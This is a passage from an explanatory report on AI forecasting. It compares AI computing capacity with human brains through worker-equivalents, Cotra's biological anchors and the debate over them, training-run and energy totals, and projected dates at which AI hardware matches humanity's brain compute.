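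The two counts also depend on different facts. New evidence about neurons would change only the number of brain-equivalents, while halving the FLOP a model needs per token would double the number of workers and leave the brain-equivalents unchanged. The worker count has the advantage that people can already run the software and measure how much computation it uses. Its weakness is that it assumes ten tokens per second amounts to one person's work.

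Actual usage gives reason to doubt this. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Exponential View, a technology newsletter, that all AI providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. At ten tokens per second per worker, this would equal 500 million workers working around the clock. Most of the tokens are probably input rather than output. Even with eight input tokens for every output token, the output would still match more than 50 million workers. But much of this activity is work like summarizing search results, which few people would count as a full-time job.

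### Long contexts and repeated attempts

The simple formula counts only the tokens a worker writes, but a model also has to process everything it reads. A programming agent may read thousands of lines of code before changing one. For each new token, the model also has to use stored information about all the text before it, so both the arithmetic and the demands on memory grow with the length of the text.

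Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The last column divides by ten tokens per second:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 600 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 50 million |

The simple formula would give 4 billion workers for the same chips, even though it assumes a model that needs about twice as much computation per token as Kimi K2.6. Reading 128,000 tokens instead of 8,000 cuts the number of workers by a factor of 40. Operators can recover some of this loss by storing the results of earlier reading and reusing them when successive requests share the same text.

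Another way to correct the count is to ask how many tokens a day's work takes. At ten tokens per second, a worker produces 288,000 in eight hours. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* proposes a much higher benchmark for future systems, from the low millions to the low tens of millions of tokens for the equivalent of one human workday. This benchmark is a target to watch rather than a measurement. If a day's work took 3 million tokens, the count would fall from 15 billion workers to about 1.4 billion, and at 30 million tokens it would fall to about 140 million. At 144 million tokens per workday, a worker would need as much computing power as a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the two methods would give the same number.

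Some companies' usage is already in the range of the benchmark. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, mostly as input, or more than 20 million per employee per day. Epoch AI estimates that about a million of each employee's daily tokens were output. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. At 288,000 tokens per workday, that would equal 17 to 87 workers per engineer. This seems far too many, since people use these tokens while still doing their own jobs.

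Models also fail at some tasks and have to try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, a task takes 1/*p* attempts on average. A model that succeeds one time in five would need five attempts, which would reduce 15 billion workers to 3 billion. This assumes that recognising a correct result takes no work. Software tests can do it automatically for some programming tasks, but checking a legal argument may take an expert almost as long as writing it. Attempts by the same model also tend to fail for the same reasons. If the model lacks an ability required for the task, *p* is zero and more attempts won't help.

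A model may do one part of a job perfectly and much faster than a person but be unable to do another part at all, so a single discount on the number of workers can't account for quality. A count of workers is more informative when it is given for a specific model and task, along with the share of results an employer would accept.

The count also depends on how the chips' owners use them. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that, by the company's estimate, less than a third of that went to serving customers. Most of the rest paid for research and development, so dividing the computing power of Anthropic's whole fleet by the amount one worker needs would greatly overstate the labour it was selling.

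Even with a fixed definition of a worker, the number of workers and the number of brain-equivalents can grow at different rates. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP/s. On this basis, Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power, and therefore the number of brain-equivalents, grew 2.6-fold.

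### Counting digital minds

Shiller instead counts individual AI systems that people might see as candidates for moral consideration. He also considers measuring the amount of computation, the individuals' welfare or their effect on society. Counting operations avoids the question of where one individual ends and another begins, but he warns that it requires some idea of what the totals mean and depends heavily on how much of the time the systems run. He counts individuals mainly by the roles they play for their users.

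In his chip-based method, the number of digital minds is proportional to the share of computing power he assigns to them. His optimistic scenario sets the share at 0.1% and measures computing power against a benchmark based on Llama-2 7B, a small language model with 7 billion weights. It gives about 500 million digital minds in 2030 and 280 billion in 2050. Assigning all computing power to digital minds would raise the 2030 figure to 500 billion. His moderate scenario uses a share of 0.01%, which alone makes the result ten times smaller.

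His other method starts from demand. He lists possible uses, such as virtual friends, personal assistants, game characters and robots, and estimates how many people might want each one and how quickly they would adopt it. He assumes a virtual friend is active for six hours per week, about as long as its user might spend talking to it. That is 1/28 of the week, so a computer that could run one such friend continuously could serve up to 28 users in turn. The total number of virtual friends could then be 28 times the number running at any moment.

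Shiller also weights some of his results by how strongly each kind of system shows the traits of a digital mind. He gives a system 1, 2 or 3 points for each of five traits, then squares the total and divides it by 225, the highest possible squared total. A virtual friend gets 14 points, which gives it a score of 0.87. To compare different uses, he multiplies the number of systems by their hours of activity per year and by this score. Simulated people and game characters are among the most numerous in his unweighted estimates, but after weighting, virtual friends and robot pets dominate the median forecast because they are active for longer.

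He warns against treating spare computing capacity as a population forecast. In most of his scenarios there are enough chips to meet demand for digital minds, so their number depends more on whether people want them and feel comfortable with them. His 95% interval spans several orders of magnitude. Not every AI worker would count as a digital mind, because much of the work could go to specialised tools with no lasting goals or personality.

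## Comparing a training run with a lifetime, with evolution and with human history

Brain-equivalents compare two rates, but a training run ends, so the relevant measure is its total computation in FLOP. Twice as many chips running for half as long do the same number of operations and produce roughly the same model. This total is usually compared with the computation in one person's upbringing or in the whole of evolution. The total for human history lies between those two.

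### Three totals

Two of the totals come from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the forecast for which Carlsmith estimated brain compute. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. For an upbringing, she counted a billion seconds, or about 32 years, from birth to peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

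For evolution, she multiplied the number of animals alive at one time by the computation each one does and by the time since the first nervous systems. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. Roughly 10²¹ nematodes are alive at any time, and she allowed each 10⁴ FLOP/s, since *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses:

10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

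Cotra gives the period as 600 million years in one place and about a billion in another. Without her rounding, either figure would double or triple the total, which makes no difference at this scale. Nematodes account for most of the total because there are so many of them. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each do 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP every second, slightly less than the nematodes' 10²⁵, and there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

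Demographers estimate that about 120 billion people have ever been born. Counting one upbringing for each of them gives a total for human history of 1.2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, about a millionth of the evolution total. This figure is rough, because many of those people died as small children and others lived far longer than 32 years. It also counts the same lessons billions of times, since every child had to learn to walk and talk, so the computation needed to discover what humanity knows could be far smaller.

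In October 2026, *The New York Times* published figures for OpenAI's training runs. They range from 18 quintillion operations for GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly an octillion (10²⁷) for GPT-6 Astra (Parekh, *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, 2026). The newspaper relied on estimates by Epoch AI, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). Our World in Data gives the estimate for GPT-6 Astra as 9.4 × 10²⁶. That is the highest on record, but about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

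| Total | FLOP | Number of upbringings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1/56,000 |
| AlphaStar, a StarCraft player (2019) | 10²³ | 1/10 |
| One upbringing | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| PaLM, a Google language model (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 940 |
| All humans ever born | 1.2 × 10³⁵ | 120 billion |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁷ |

The last column depends on the estimate for one brain. At 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain, training AlphaStar in 2019 already took ten upbringings' worth of computation. At 10¹⁷, training GPT-6 Astra took only about nine, and at 10²¹ it took about a thousandth of one.

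Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that pace the largest training run would match human history in 13 years and evolution in 22, but the pace can't last that long. Chips in use at the start of 2026 drew 670 watts for every 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that efficiency, the 10⁴¹ FLOP needed to match evolution would take as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 12,000 years.

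### How Cotra used the totals

Cotra did not expect 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough to train transformative AI. Even assuming that an upbringing was the right comparison, she put the median requirement about a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, though she called that factor somewhat arbitrary. Machines needed much more practice than people. GPT-3, for instance, learned from 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with advantages, such as a rough grasp of faces or of how objects move. Paul Christiano also found that human inventions tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts.

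She then adjusted her estimate because nobody had yet built such a system. AlphaStar cost only about a million dollars to train, and if a slightly larger run could transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of everything up to 10²⁷, which moved the median to 10²⁸.

The lifetime and evolution totals, which she called anchors, had little weight in her forecast:

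| Hypothesis | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

The three neural-network hypotheses start from a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her estimate for a brain. She extrapolated the number of examples it would need from how data requirements had grown with size in existing networks. Training computation also depends on the horizon, which is how long a model must act before it becomes clear how well it did. If each example takes a year instead of half a minute, training takes about a million times as much computation. The genome anchor also assumes long horizons, but its model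 has only about 750 million adjustable numbers, as many as the human genome has bytes.

According to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, combining this table with trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Passing the lifetime figure

PaLM's training compute passed 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, according to an online textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA. The model could write fluent text, but it could not replace an educated 32-year-old. In August of that year, Cotra was somewhat surprised at how few language-model products were useful for more than novelty. She was thinking of assistants that could write emails or do simple shopping.

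This showed that an upbringing's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of the time, but not that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little in principle. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, including its learning, some program could get from a newborn's abilities to an adult's with that much computation. Nobody knows how to write that program, and that figure excludes whatever it takes to produce the newborn.

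In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra checked predictions she had made in January. By August 2026, several AI systems had perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified. But she knew of no AI that had organised a wedding for 100 guests on its own, and was unsure whether one could manage a child's birthday party. A person who could prove those theorems would find the party easy, so models have not developed abilities in the same order as humans, and no single human age describes them.

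GPT-6 Astra's training run came close to the 10²⁷ FLOP that Cotra first chose as the median for the lifetime anchor. But her totals assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, a run of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is well above her adjusted lifetime median of 10²⁸, yet the world economy is not growing at 30% a year. This counts only mildly against the lifetime anchor because her range around the median spans many orders of magnitude. The run's 2020 equivalent is still below the 10³¹ FLOP of the short-horizon hypothesis.

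### Do biological totals say anything about machines?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. He argued that a machine won't use computation the way a brain does, so the amount a brain uses reveals little about how much a machine needs. A brain also runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. He argued that the computation needed depends on what people know about building minds, and he expected a new approach to make the old calculations irrelevant. He also pointed to the record of past forecasts, starting with Moravec's 1988 forecast of strong AI by about 2010. He thought that two years before AI arrived, people would still be publishing estimates of this kind that put it 30 years away.

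Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard. But in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Cold Takes), he defended the method as a way of setting limits. On this view, the evolution total can set a limit even if engineers build AI in a different way. If that much computation would be enough even for a crude search, a cleverer method can only make AI arrive sooner.

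Cotra thought it about 90% likely that evolution's total computation, or less, would be enough with 2020 methods. Animal populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can still die of bad luck. Machines had also learned to recognise objects with far less computation than evolution used to produce that ability. At 10²⁵ FLOP/s, AlphaStar's entire training run equals about a hundredth of a second of evolution, and GPT-6 Astra's equals about a minute and a half. If machines had to match evolution's computation, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons. These comparisons are strong evidence that the evolution total is far too high as an estimate, but they don't count against using it as an upper limit.

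It is less clear whether the evolutionary anchor is a safe upper limit. In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere (2022) objected that it counts the animals' nervous systems but not their environment, which a simulated evolution would also have to compute. Cotra expected an environment to take much less computation than the model acting in it. That is plausible for a model the size of a brain, but a worm's nervous system, at 10⁴ FLOP/s, could easily take less computation than the soil around it.

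*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects other corrections. Simulating the Earth molecule by molecule would raise the total to 10⁶⁰ FLOP, though a thermodynamic estimate for the same simulation gives 10⁴⁵. Another correction, of up to a factor of a million, allows for the possibility that evolution on Earth was lucky. People can only ask how intelligence evolved on a planet where it did, and most similar planets might need many more attempts. The review itself argues for a lower total, of at most 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP based on food energy or 6 × 10⁴⁰ based on the energy used by brains. It estimates how much energy animals could have consumed and assumes that they computed no more per joule than humans do.

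*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a 2026 essay that sides with Yudkowsky, makes a more basic objection about the worms. It argues that the computation done by nematodes has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that a method which produces such a number should not be trusted elsewhere. Multiplying rough estimates works well when each one is nearly right. If five estimates are each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of four or five. But if one of the estimates is irrelevant, improving the others does not fix the result, and averaging that result with other estimates only hides the problem.

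This is a good objection to giving the evolution anchor a 10% chance of being roughly right. It is weaker against the upper limit, because counting irrelevant worms makes a limit looser without making it wrong. But current chips would need thousands of years of the Earth's sunlight to reach that limit, so it is little help in predicting whether AI will arrive in 2030 or 2080.

### Cotra's revisions and what events have shown

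Cotra (2022) moved her own dates earlier in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her most important reason was that she had imagined a system that could do almost any scientific job, when one that automated most AI research would soon lead to the rest. She also no longer thought that the first such system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, so long horizons seemed less necessary. Finally, she added an anchor based on larger successors to GPT-3, which gave more weight to low totals.

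Alexander blamed a different part of the model in his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make each FLOP about 1.3 times as effective each year, but Epoch AI later estimated 3 times. Together with faster growth in computing, this made effective training compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected. Over six years, that is a 1.5 million-fold increase instead of about 2,200-fold. John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a 2023 model based on Cotra's and got human-level AI in 2030.

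Cotra had based her assumption mainly on one study of image classifiers, and admitted that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. A critic writing as Nostalgebraist had already pointed this out. But the assumption of slow algorithmic progress can't be the whole explanation, since her 2022 revision came mostly from the lower bar and the shorter horizons.

Yudkowsky was right that the 2050s were too late, and that the report's precise-looking median was a poor guide to the date. He also expected a new approach, but progress since 2020 has come largely from training similar networks with much more computation, as Cotra's model assumed. Her forecasts of how fast spending would rise and prices would fall were close. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* counts it in Yudkowsky's favour that, since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models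 compute for longer before they answer. Alexander considers this change too small to count as a new paradigm. The paper also quotes estimates of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training GPT-5 and more than 10²⁶ for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If a newer and better model can take less computation to train, the training total alone is not a reliable measure of ability.

The biological part of the model has held up worst. According to the same essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised Cotra's work, kept her method of projecting computing power but replaced the anchors with his own estimate of how much AI would need. Alexander found that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast, which also suggests that the lifetime and evolution totals had little effect on it. Nothing has contradicted Karnofsky's upper limit, but no training run so far could have done so.

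Cotra's more recent forecasts are about what models can do and don't start from biological totals. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, March 2026), she wrote that her January predictions about software already looked much too conservative. By August she judged that milestones across several fields were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

### Childhood or evolution?

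The lifetime and evolution totals differ by a factor of 10¹⁷ because they are based on different ideas of how a brain gets its abilities. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* notes that the computation used to "train" a human brain has no obvious single meaning.

The small size of the genome is a reason to compare a training run with a childhood rather than with evolution. The genome holds about 750 million bytes, so even if all of it described the brain, it would have only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Evolution therefore can't have set the synaptic weights one by one, and most of the detail must come from growth and experience. But a short description can still contain a very good learning method. Newborn brains come with a layout, drives and ways of learning that evolution selected over hundreds of millions of years, while a new language model starts from random weights.

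Commenters under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* disagreed about how much experience a child gets. If the senses deliver a million bits per second, they deliver 10¹⁵ bits in a billion seconds. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, at no more than 20 bits each, come to at most 6 × 10¹² bits. By this measure the child gets over a hundred times as much data as the model, although the model was trained on far more words than any person could read. Much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, so neither count shows which of them learns more efficiently.

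An example in Cotra's 2026 review of her predictions shows how the choice of period changes the answer. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which she thought was close to the time a ten-year-old would need. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the child's brain would do 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time. Cotra estimates that a frontier model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so Claude could process 450 million tokens with the same amount of computation. She concluded that Claude seemed significantly more efficient than the child at learning the game.

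But both players had already learned a great deal. Ten years of the child's life add about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's is about 3,000 times as large. When this earlier learning is included, the child has used far less computation than the model. A comparison that also counts a share of evolution for the child should count the experiments and earlier models that the model's developers needed, and allow for the model having learned from text people had already written.

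A single training run corresponds most closely to childhood, because in both a learner with a fixed design becomes capable. Evolution corresponds to the research that produced the design, including the failed attempts. Training is still a poor match for childhood, because the model also has to learn some of what a baby inherits.

### The energy version

In 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, defended the energy used by AI with the remark that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", which Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*, quotes. This version of the comparison has the advantage that it needs no estimate of brain compute. A human body runs on about 100 watts:

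100 watts × 20 years × 8,760 hours per year ≈ 17.5 megawatt-hours

The brain's own share, at 20 watts, is 3.5 megawatt-hours.

The energy OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra can be estimated from the training total of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip delivers 6.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on real work and draws 670 watts, the chips use about 270 gigawatt-hours. Doubling this to include the rest of the data centre gives 540 gigawatt-hours, as much as the bodies of 31,000 people use while growing up. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three, because newer chips would use less energy and chips used inefficiently would use more.

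The human figure counts almost nothing but the energy in food, leaving out the energy used by farms, transport, heating, schools and hospitals. Worldwide energy use averages roughly 2,400 watts per person, which comes to about 420 megawatt-hours over 20 years. By that measure, the training run uses as much energy as about 1,300 upbringings. This number is too low, because much of the energy counted per person has nothing to do with raising children.

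The figure for the model leaves out failed runs, research experiments, chip manufacturing and the energy needed to answer questions after training. On the other hand, a trained model can serve any number of people, while an upbringing produces one adult. Spread over 100 million users, the model's 540 gigawatt-hours comes to 5.4 kilowatt-hours each, about what a human body uses in two days.

The comparison has another weakness as a defence of AI's energy use. People don't raise children to obtain trained workers, and the children will need food whether or not anyone builds a model. A training run therefore adds to the energy used to raise them, unless the model saves energy elsewhere.

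## Adding up every human brain

Multiplying the estimate for one brain by the number of people alive gives a total for all of humanity. With 8.1 billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each:

8.1 × 10⁹ people × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s

At 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain, the total is 8.1 × 10²² FLOP/s, and at 10¹⁷ it is 8.1 × 10²⁶. Kurzweil's total of 10²⁶ is in the upper part of this range.

An estimate for all human brains is no more certain than the estimate for one. Differences in the number of synapses people have mostly cancel in such a large sum. But nobody knows how much computation to allow for a synapse, and a mistake about that affects every brain in the same way. If the figure for one brain is a hundred times too low, the total is too. The sum also treats people as separate machines running side by side, which may be a poor description of a society.

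The world's AI chips, at 30 million H100e, have a peak speed of 3 × 10²² FLOP/s, or 1/270 of the middle total. The hardware figure is also uncertain, but much less so than the brain total. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites Epoch AI data from July 2026 in which 12 million H100e make up about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. This implies a stock of about 44 million H100e, which would raise the ratio to about 1/180.

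### Dates of parity

Writers often turn this ratio into a date by asking when the hardware will equal the total for humanity. If the hardware grows by a constant factor each year, the answer is:

years to parity = log(total for humanity ÷ hardware now) ÷ log(growth per year)

The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Starting from 3 × 10²² FLOP/s in the middle of 2026 and tripling every year, it would reach 8.1 × 10²⁴ after log 270 ÷ log 3 ≈ 5.1 years, in 2031. The other estimates for one brain give very different dates:

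| FLOP/s for one brain | Total for humanity | AI chips as a share of it | Parity at 3-fold growth | Parity at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8.1 × 10²² | 37% | 2027 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.37% | 2031 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁷ | 8.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.0037% | 2035 | 2037 |

The highest estimate in the table is 10,000 times the lowest. With hardware tripling every year, the choice of estimate alone moves the date of parity by up to 8.4 years. At 10²¹ FLOP/s per brain, parity would not come until 2044.

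If the whole stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, the gap between the earliest and latest dates in the table would widen to ten years. Quarterly sales have grown at that rate since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There were some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only have reflected a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

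AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 to accompany a scenario of rapid AI progress, gives the early date some support. It projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027. It assumed that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that production would grow 1.65-fold, for combined growth of about 2.25-fold a year. The stock has roughly followed that path so far. A hundred million H100e would have a peak speed of 10²³ FLOP/s, more than the lowest total for humanity.

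Correcting the hardware figure changes the dates much less. Counting only the chips that are running, at 65% of their peak speed, roughly halves the figure and delays parity by about seven months. Using 44 million H100e instead of 30 million brings parity forward by about four months.

Memory makes a bigger difference. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks have about 100 gigabytes of fast memory per H100e, so 30 million H100e with the same ratio would have 3 × 10¹⁸ bytes. At one byte per synapse, 8.1 billion different brains would need between 8 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²⁴ bytes. If memory also tripled every year, it would reach those amounts between about 2038 and 2040, seven to nine years after arithmetic reached parity at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain. Copies that shared one set of memories could be run sooner, once arithmetic reached parity, but they would not be much like humanity.

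### Which people to count

The sum of all human brains includes babies, people who are asleep and people watching television. That total may be right for a claim about all human thought. But the right comparison is with people who are working if the claim is that machines could do the world's work, and with researchers if the claim is about scientific progress.

Suppose 3.5 billion people have jobs and each works 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. On average, about 800 million of them are working at any moment:

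3.5 × 10⁹ people × (2,000 ÷ 8,760) × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 8 × 10²³ FLOP/s

That is a tenth of the total for humanity.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, estimates the number of researchers in full-time equivalents. These are the hours people spend on research and development divided by the hours normally worked in the same period (Our World in Data, 2026), so a professor who spends half her time teaching counts as half a researcher. The figures cover public and private employers and include the social sciences and humanities.

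UNESCO's count for 2013 was 7.8 million, according to *How many people in the world do research and development?*. Its 2021 Science Report found that the number of scientists rose by 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, as Global Issues' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* (2021) notes. Applying this growth to the 2013 count gives 8.9 million, or roughly nine million:

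9 × 10⁶ researchers × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

The true number today is probably higher. If growth continued at the same pace, there would be about 11 million researchers in 2026. *How many people in the world do research and development?* also argues that UNESCO's figure must be too low, because it uses data from the G20 countries, while universities in more than 160 countries award doctorates. But the G20 includes most of the largest research systems, so counting the missing researchers is unlikely to raise the figure anywhere near tenfold.

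If one brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the world's AI chips, at 3 × 10²² FLOP/s, already have about three times the computing power of nine million researchers. The two would be equal at 3.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, and Carlsmith's probabilities for a brain-like model give only a slightly better than even chance that the true figure is lower. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain, the researchers would have 30 times as much computing power as the chips.

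The figure of 9 × 10²¹ counts each researcher's brain day and night, whereas the figure for employed people counts only working hours. Counting researchers in the same way, at 2,000 hours a year, leaves about two million brains at work on average. The table shows both versions, with parity dates that assume threefold growth from the middle of 2026:

| People counted | Brains at any moment | FLOP/s at 10¹⁵ each | Parity at 10¹³ | Parity at 10¹⁵ | Parity at 10¹⁷ |
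|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, day and night | 8.1 billion | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 2027 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Employed people, working hours | 800 million | 8 × 10²³ | passed | 2029 | 2033 |
| Researchers, day and night | 9 million | 9 × 10²¹ | passed | passed | 2029 |
| Researchers, working hours | 2 million | 2 × 10²¹ | passed | passed | 2028 |

The largest total is about 4,000 times the smallest, so the choice of population matters almost as much as the choice of estimate for one brain's computing power. Using the same chips and the same brain estimate, a writer could correctly report either that AI has 0.4% of humanity's computing power or that it has 15 times the computing power of the world's researchers at work. Neither figure means much unless readers know who was counted and for how many hours.

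The comparison also has to treat working hours the same way for people and machines. AI chips can run all day, and their peak speed assumes that they do. People also think usefully outside working hours; a mathematician may solve a problem on a walk. Counting only paid hours therefore favours the machines, but counting every hour includes a lot of human thought unrelated to work.

### Earlier totals

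Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, made the best-known early comparison between brains and the world's computers, comparing all the machines with a single brain. They tracked 60 analogue and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007, and estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007, a capacity that had grown by 58% a year.

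To put the number in perspective, they wrote that it was "in the same ballpark area as the maximum number of nerve impulses" in one human brain per second. Popular Science, in *All the Digital Data In the World*, quoted the sentence under a headline that equated the world's digital data with one brain, although the comparison was about computing speed, not data. A press release from the University of Southern California kept the comparison to computing but left out the word "maximum".

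On his website, Hilbert gives a more exact version of the comparison, in which the world's computers matched the maximum nerve impulses of one person in 1999 and 64 people in 2007. This maximum implies 10¹⁷ impulses per second for each brain. To reach that total with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, every synapse would have to receive between 100 and 1,000 spikes a second, and the body couldn't supply enough energy for this. A more realistic rate is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second for each brain. If one spike counts as one instruction, the computers of 2007 then equalled between 6,400 and 640,000 brains.

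The result also depends on what counts as a computer. The figure of 6.4 × 10¹⁸ excludes chips built for a single purpose, such as graphics processors. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* quotes a longer account of the same inventory, which gives general-purpose and specialised chips a combined capacity of about 2 × 10²⁰ instructions per second in 2007, some 30 times more. In 1986 the combined figure was 7.3 × 10¹⁴, less than the estimate of 10¹⁵ for one brain.

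AI Impacts made its own estimate for the end of 2015, starting from how much people spent on hardware. Sales were somewhere between $300 billion and $1,500 billion a year, and the cheapest hardware cost about $3 for a billion FLOP/s:

$300 billion ÷ $3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s = 10²⁰ FLOP/s

$1,500 billion ÷ $3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s = 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

If hardware lasts three years, the world had three times as much, or 3 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. AI Impacts thought the true figure was probably lower, perhaps by up to a factor of four, because sales had been growing and much of the hardware was not the cheapest kind. But a reduction that large would have put the bottom of the range below the inventory's figure for 2007, and the world was unlikely to have lost computing power since then, so AI Impacts settled on 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

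AI Impacts also used spending to check other people's estimates. The researcher Vipul Naik had extrapolated from the same inventory and suggested 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP/s for 2014. AI Impacts calculated that maintaining that much hardware would have cost 13% to 1,300% of the world's annual economic output.

AI Impacts used a median estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s per brain, which made all the world's hardware equal to 200 to 1,500 people. Its lowest estimate for a brain, 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and its highest for hardware raised that to 50 million people. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the hardware would have equalled 200,000 to 1.5 million people.

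AI Impacts also projected these numbers forward. It compared its estimate with the one for 2007, calculated that hardware had grown by at most 25% a year, and used that rate for most of its projections. It also tried 86%, the growth rate of specialised chips up to 2007. Its estimates for one brain went up to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. For a constant population of 7.3 billion, these inputs give parity dates from about 2024 to 2166. With the median brain estimate and 25% growth, parity comes between 2084 and 2094.

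Most of the difference from the dates in the 2030s comes from the brain estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is a thousand times Carlsmith's middle value, and the growth rate of 25% a year. Even at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that growth rate would have put parity between about 2054 and 2063. Slow growth also makes uncertainty about the brain matter more, because hardware growing at 25% a year takes 41 years to increase 10,000-fold.

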